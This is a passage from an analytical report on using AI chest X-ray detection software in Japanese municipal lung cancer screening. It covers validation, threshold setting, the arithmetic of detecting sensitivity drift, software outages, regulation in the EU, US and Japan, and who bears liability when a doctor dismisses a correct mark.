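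Tochigi's municipal screening found between about 230 and 330 lung cancers over five years. The software could read films from 280 such cases in about an hour and a half, which would be enough to estimate its sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Reading 10,000 normal films would take another two and a half days and give the rate of false alarms. The service should also include cancers that doctors diagnosed after a negative screen, which it could find through a cancer registry. Without them, it would learn only how well the software detects cancers that its readers had already found.

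The same films can be used to choose the threshold, preferably with some set aside to check the choice. This requires the manufacturer to supply scores. Basar and colleagues found that the software caught 77% of visible nodules at the factory setting of 0.50. They had only yes-or-no results at that setting, so they could not tell whether another threshold would have worked better. Separate thresholds for different machines seem sensible if each has enough cases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the right threshold is hard to estimate for small groups of patients.

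After that, the service should keep the collection and rerun it before every update. Because the films stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the software. The collection can't show how the software handles films from a new X-ray machine, so the service would need to compare the first few thousand films from that machine with those from the old one.

Image quality needs checking before the software reads the film, ideally while the person being screened is still there, so the radiographer can repeat the exposure. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built automatic tools for this using films from 39 centres in seven countries. A radiographer would still have to decide whether a poor image justified more radiation.

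### How long a fall in sensitivity stays hidden

The software company Harrison.ai argued in a petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that radiologists would readily notice changes that made detection software less safe. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency disagreed because doctors may not know whether a patient has the disease until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

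The arithmetic supports the agency. Suppose software has caught 75% of cancers and its sensitivity drops. Let *p*₀ be the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. A service that accepts a 5% risk of a false alert and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop needs roughly this many confirmed cancers:

cancers needed = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Dividing by Tochigi's rate of about one lung cancer for every 1,230 people gives the number of films.

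| Sensitivity falls from 75% to | Cancers needed | Films needed | Time at Tochigi's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 32 | 39,000 | 6 months |
| 60% | 56 | 69,000 | 11 months |
| 65% | 124 | 153,000 | 2 years |
| 70% | 480 | 590,000 | 7½ years |

Doctors also need time to confirm each cancer. At a service of Tochigi's size, the software could therefore miss an additional tenth of the people with cancer for two years before the service's own figures made the decline clear. Ten such services using the same version would all have the same fault, so by pooling their records they could detect the decline in about ten weeks. This seems a strong reason for a national body to collect the results.

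A fall in the software's sensitivity to tuberculosis is easier to detect where the disease is common. At the rate in Fehr's South African study, about one person in 100, detecting a ten-point fall would take about 12,400 people. But the programme would have to test people whose films the software had cleared, which most programmes don't do.

Changes in the flag rate can be detected much sooner. If the share of Tochigi's municipal films with a mark rose from 16.1% to 18%, the same method would detect the rise after about 2,400 films, or in less than two weeks. Either of the updates above would have stood out within days. The service should track this rate for each machine and site, along with how often doctors disagree with the software. Some alerts will be false because the mix of people changes from week to week, as Kelly and colleagues found in London.

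A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the software is working. If it stopped marking ten of the 64 cancers Tochigi found in 2023 and nothing else changed, the number of people it flagged would fall from 12,680 to 12,670. To find that kind of blind spot, someone has to check the earlier films of people diagnosed with cancer, including films that the doctor read as normal and the software didn't flag. Re-reading films at random finds few misses when disease is rare. Re-reading those that scored just below the threshold should find more, but the service still needs to re-read some at random, because a lesion in a blind spot may score close to zero.

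### When the software stops

Tochigi screens about 3,200 people a week. If software did the second reads and failed for a week, covering for it would take as much reading as six doctors normally do in a week. If the failure is short, waiting for the software to be fixed is probably better, because it could work through a week's backlog in about 18 hours and a week's delay matters little in yearly screening. A long failure is more serious, particularly if the service has let its second readers go.

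The worst case is software that keeps running with a fault. If the service found the fault after three months, it would have to reread about 41,000 films, which would take one doctor about a year and a half. It could reread fewer only if it had recorded the software version, threshold, score and marks for each film.

### What regulators allow

In the European Union, a CE mark covers the use the manufacturer has declared, which can include working alone, as it does for ChestLink on normal chest films. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the breast screening company Vara received a similar certificate in September 2026 for normal mammograms. Walston and colleagues point out that neither the CE mark nor FDA clearance shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups, and manufacturers don't have to publish the evidence.

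Whether software can count as one of a programme's two readers depends on the screening rules, not on its certificate. Britain's breast screening programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues say this would have to change before software could replace one of them. In Germany, JIRA says doctors must use detection software in CT screening for lung cancer from April 2026, but that rule does not make the software a separate reader.

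The United States has no established place for software as a second reader of chest films. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let some manufacturers sell four types of product without review before sale. The products assist a doctor by detecting lesions, helping to characterise them, doing both, or moving urgent cases up the queue. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. It had looked at several years of applications that it eventually cleared for one type of detection software. It had put every one of them on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers had won clearance before.

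The FDA allows some updates without a new application if it has approved a plan for them in advance. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* describes such a plan for a chest product that marks findings in six regions. These plans should bring improvements to hospitals sooner, but each hospital still has to check its own threshold. The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants every site to have quality programmes before, during and after it introduces AI, and eventually wants a system of accreditation.

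Japan's evaluation criteria for AI imaging software describe its output as a "second opinion" that supports a doctor's diagnosis, meaning assisted reading. The municipal guideline still requires two doctors. The device makers' association, AI医療機器協議会 (2026), cites IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, as a foreign precedent. It is a weak precedent for chest films because a reader has to check them for many diseases.

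### When a doctor dismisses a correct mark

In a 2018 notice to the prefectures, *人工知能（AI）を用いた診断、治療等の支援を行うプログラムの利用と医師法第17条の規定との関係について*, Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) stated that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis and bears final responsibility for it. The doctor is therefore responsible if the software marks a tumour and the doctor dismisses the mark, or if both miss it. The notice does not settle how a court would divide compensation between the doctor, the screening service and the manufacturer.

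The stored mark could make the doctor look more careless than they were. Screening doctors have to dismiss nearly all the software's marks, and even when a patient has cancer, the mark may be in the wrong place, as it often was in the overruled cases that Warren and colleagues examined. A fair review would need the original marks, the earlier films and a note of the doctor's reason for not acting.

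Fear of blame could cancel out the work the software saves. If one doctor has to answer for a decision that two used to share, recalling everyone the software flags may feel safer than dismissing hundreds of false marks. Tochigi's third reader helps because the doctor who first called the film normal doesn't have to decide alone whether to dismiss the software's mark. The service would still have to state in writing which doctor makes the final decision.

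Manufacturers have more to answer for when the software is defective. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect could claim against its maker. The directive is little help to a patient whose tumour the software marked correctly. It is also unclear whether the software is defective if it misses a faint nodule because the screening programme chose a high threshold to limit false alarms. A doctor reading beside the software may not know what that threshold is.
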